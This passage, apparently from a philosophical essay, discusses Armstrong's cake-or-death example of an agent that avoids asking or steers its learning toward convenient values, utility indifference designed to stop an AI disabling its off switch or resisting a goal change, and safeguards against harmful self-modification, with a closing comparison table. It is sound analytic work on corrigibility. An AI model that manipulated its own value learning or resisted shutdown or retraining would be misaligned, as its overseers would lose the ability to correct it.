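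His example is an agent that doesn't know whether to bake cakes for people or kill them, and gives each answer a 50 per cent probability. It can bake one cake or kill three people. Each cake is worth 1 if baking is right, and each death is worth 1 if killing is right. Before acting, the agent can ask a programmer which is right.

A badly designed agent judges its later actions by its present values, which give cakes and deaths a weight of 0.5 each. If it doesn't ask which it should value, it will cause three deaths, for a value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks and the answer is "cake", it will bake one cake, for a value of 0.5. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, for a value of 1.5. Asking therefore has an average value of 1, which is less than the 1.5 from not asking, so the agent doesn't ask.

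This agent resists learning for the same reason that Omohundro's agent protects its goals. Its designers could instead make it judge each action by the values it would have when it acts. The cake would then be worth 1 after the answer "cake", and the deaths would be worth 3 after the answer "death". The average is 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

But suppose the agent can predict that the programmer will say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't ask, and kills three people. If making cakes had been easier than killing people, it would have asked. Armstrong lists subtler ways an intelligent agent could steer what it learns, such as asking leading questions, choosing a moment when people are tired, or bribing them. People steer their own learning too. Someone who suspects that visiting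 a slaughterhouse would make them give up meat may decide not to go.

Under Armstrong's solution, an agent that knows it will be told the answer is "cake" should already believe it. More generally, whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to assign to each answer later must equal the probability it assigns now. A probability of 50 per cent may rise to 100 or fall to 0, but the average of the possible results must still be 50. He calls this requirement "conservation of expected ethics".

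This condition still lets the agent pick an adviser who will give it easier goals. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which before it acts. One adviser always says that the easier option is the moral one. A second adviser's answers don't depend on which is easier. With either adviser, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of ending up valuing cake. But it expects to make 3 of whatever it ends up valuing if it consults the first adviser, and only 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 if it consults the second, so it consults the first. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, including which option is easier. He does not know how to build such an agent, and suspects that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

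*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) distinguishes two standards for a learning process. A process is unriggable if the agent cannot push it towards the goal the agent prefers. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so that learning values is like learning any other fact. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones still allow manipulation. With the flattering adviser, for example, the agent can't make "cake" a likelier answer but can arrange for the answer to be convenient.

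The stricter standard, if applied to people, would forbid much of what we usually admire. An alcoholic who avoids bars and a selfish man who volunteers at a hospice to become kinder are both trying to influence their later values. Unlike the agent with the flatterer, they are not looking for values that are easy to satisfy. A rule that permitted their efforts and forbade the agent's would have to depend on motives, and the stricter standard doesn't.

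### Making an agent indifferent

Designers could remove an agent's reason to care whether its values change, instead of stopping it from steering them. Armstrong developed this idea from earlier work on off switches. An AI with a goal has a reason to disable its off switch. Designers could remove that reason by adjusting the AI's utility function so that it values being switched off exactly as much as continuing to run.

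For a change of goals, the adjustment is a payment that cancels any gain or loss. If an agent changes from utility function u to utility function v, it afterwards maximizes

v − (what it expected from v after the change) + (what it would have expected from u without the change).

Suppose an agent makes paperclips, valued by a utility function u, and expects a utility of 10 if it continues. Its designers plan to make it value stamps instead, using a utility function v, from which it would expect a utility of 4. A correction applied at the change subtracts the 4 and adds the 10, so the agent's expected total is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, the same as before. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues u as if nothing were going to change, then pursues v after the switch, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch.

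*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes several methods for this kind of transition. These methods work even if the designers do not fully understand what the agent's rewards imply, which is a considerable advantage over the Last Judge, who has to understand the predicted future to evaluate it.

Armstrong acknowledges that an agent indifferent to changes in its values will sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. For example, an agent about to switch from valuing paperclips to valuing stamps would use up all the paper in the world to make one more paperclip, although it will soon need the paper for stamps. An indifferent agent also may not maintain the mechanism that changes its values, and may build other agents that lack it. Designers could add a wish to learn, but the agent would then no longer be exactly indifferent.

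Unlike most of the other safeguards, indifference stops an agent from clinging to its original values. It does not protect the agent from acquiring worse ones. The agent accepts only the changes its designers have authorized, so whether its values improve or worsen depends on how well the designers choose. An indifferent Gandhi would not object to the murder pill if his designers had authorized it.

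### Options that are better not offered

An extra option can harm people because they sometimes choose badly. An agent that always chose perfectly could decline any harmful option, so an extra one could harm it only if others reacted to its having that option. In Wright's novel, helpful machines sell almost any alteration of the mind, including ruinous ones, to anyone who asks. Yudkowsky calls such opportunities devil's offers. He thinks giving people powers beyond their own does not always help them, because one moment of weakness may destroy them.

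Suppose someone has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of accepting an offer that would ruin them. If the days are independent, the chance that they accept such an offer within 100 years, or about 36,500 days, is about 97 per cent.

Yudkowsky suggests giving people less help the more dangerous a change is. There might be no brain surgery kits for sale, so anyone who wanted to stimulate their own pleasure centres would have to build the equipment. For the most dangerous changes, there might not even be textbooks, so people would have to discover the science themselves. This is gentler than a ban because, as with gravity, people are unlikely to resent the obstacle and can overcome it with enough study and work.

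He hopes that by the time people can work out a dangerous change unaided, they will know better than to make it. Suber expects the tools to arrive before the understanding, which is a reason to doubt this. Someone who worked out the surgery alone might know enough to perform it but not enough to repair the damage. Without textbooks, they also could not learn from other people's mistakes.

The rule also denies help to people who would use it well. An alcoholic who has wanted to be sober for twenty years would have to become a neuroscientist first. If she instead had to keep wanting the change for, say, ten hours, the wait would stop a passing impulse and hardly delay her. But waiting would not protect Gandhi from the graded pills, because at each stage his wish for the next pill is steady.

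### The safeguards compared

The table assumes that each safeguard works as intended:

| Safeguard | Unforeseen side effects | A series of approved steps | A miserable successor | Legitimate moral growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change that expires | Ends those that belong to the edit | Fails if each restored self approves a little more | Ends the misery on time | Allows it if the benefits appear during the trial |
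| Backup with advance instructions | Reverses those the instructions cover | Stops it if the instructions refer to the first self's values | Rescues it if the instructions cover its case | Blocks it if a contented successor cannot cancel them |
| Trial on a copy | Reveals those that appear during the trial | Fails if each version judges only the next | Spares the original but not the copy | Blocks what the original cannot appreciate |
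| Last Judge | Stops those visible in the predicted result | Stops it if the end looks bad enough | Stops it if the prediction shows the misery | Blocks whatever horrifies the judge |
| Argument between first and last selves | Helps only if one of them knows about them | Stops where the first self is no longer convinced | Helps if the successor can describe its misery | Allows only what argument can justify to the first self |
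| Limit on the number of steps | Does not prevent them | Stops it unless later selves raise the limit | Fails if the misery comes early | Blocks long development |
| Fixed stopping point | Misses those that occur before it | Stops it if someone else enforces the limit | Fails if the misery comes early | Blocks everything beyond the point |
| Adjusting principles and desires together | Does not prevent them | Slows it by letting desires correct principles | Gives no special protection | Allows some, but may discard a good principle |
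| Learning that the agent cannot steer | Does not prevent them | Stops only the agent's own steering | Gives no special protection | Allows learning but not deliberate self-improvement |
| Indifference to a change of values | Does not prevent them | Does not stop it | Gives no protection | Allows whatever the designers authorize |
| Withholding dangerous options | Prevents those of changes people cannot make unaided | Slows it | Makes one less likely | Delays helpful changes too |
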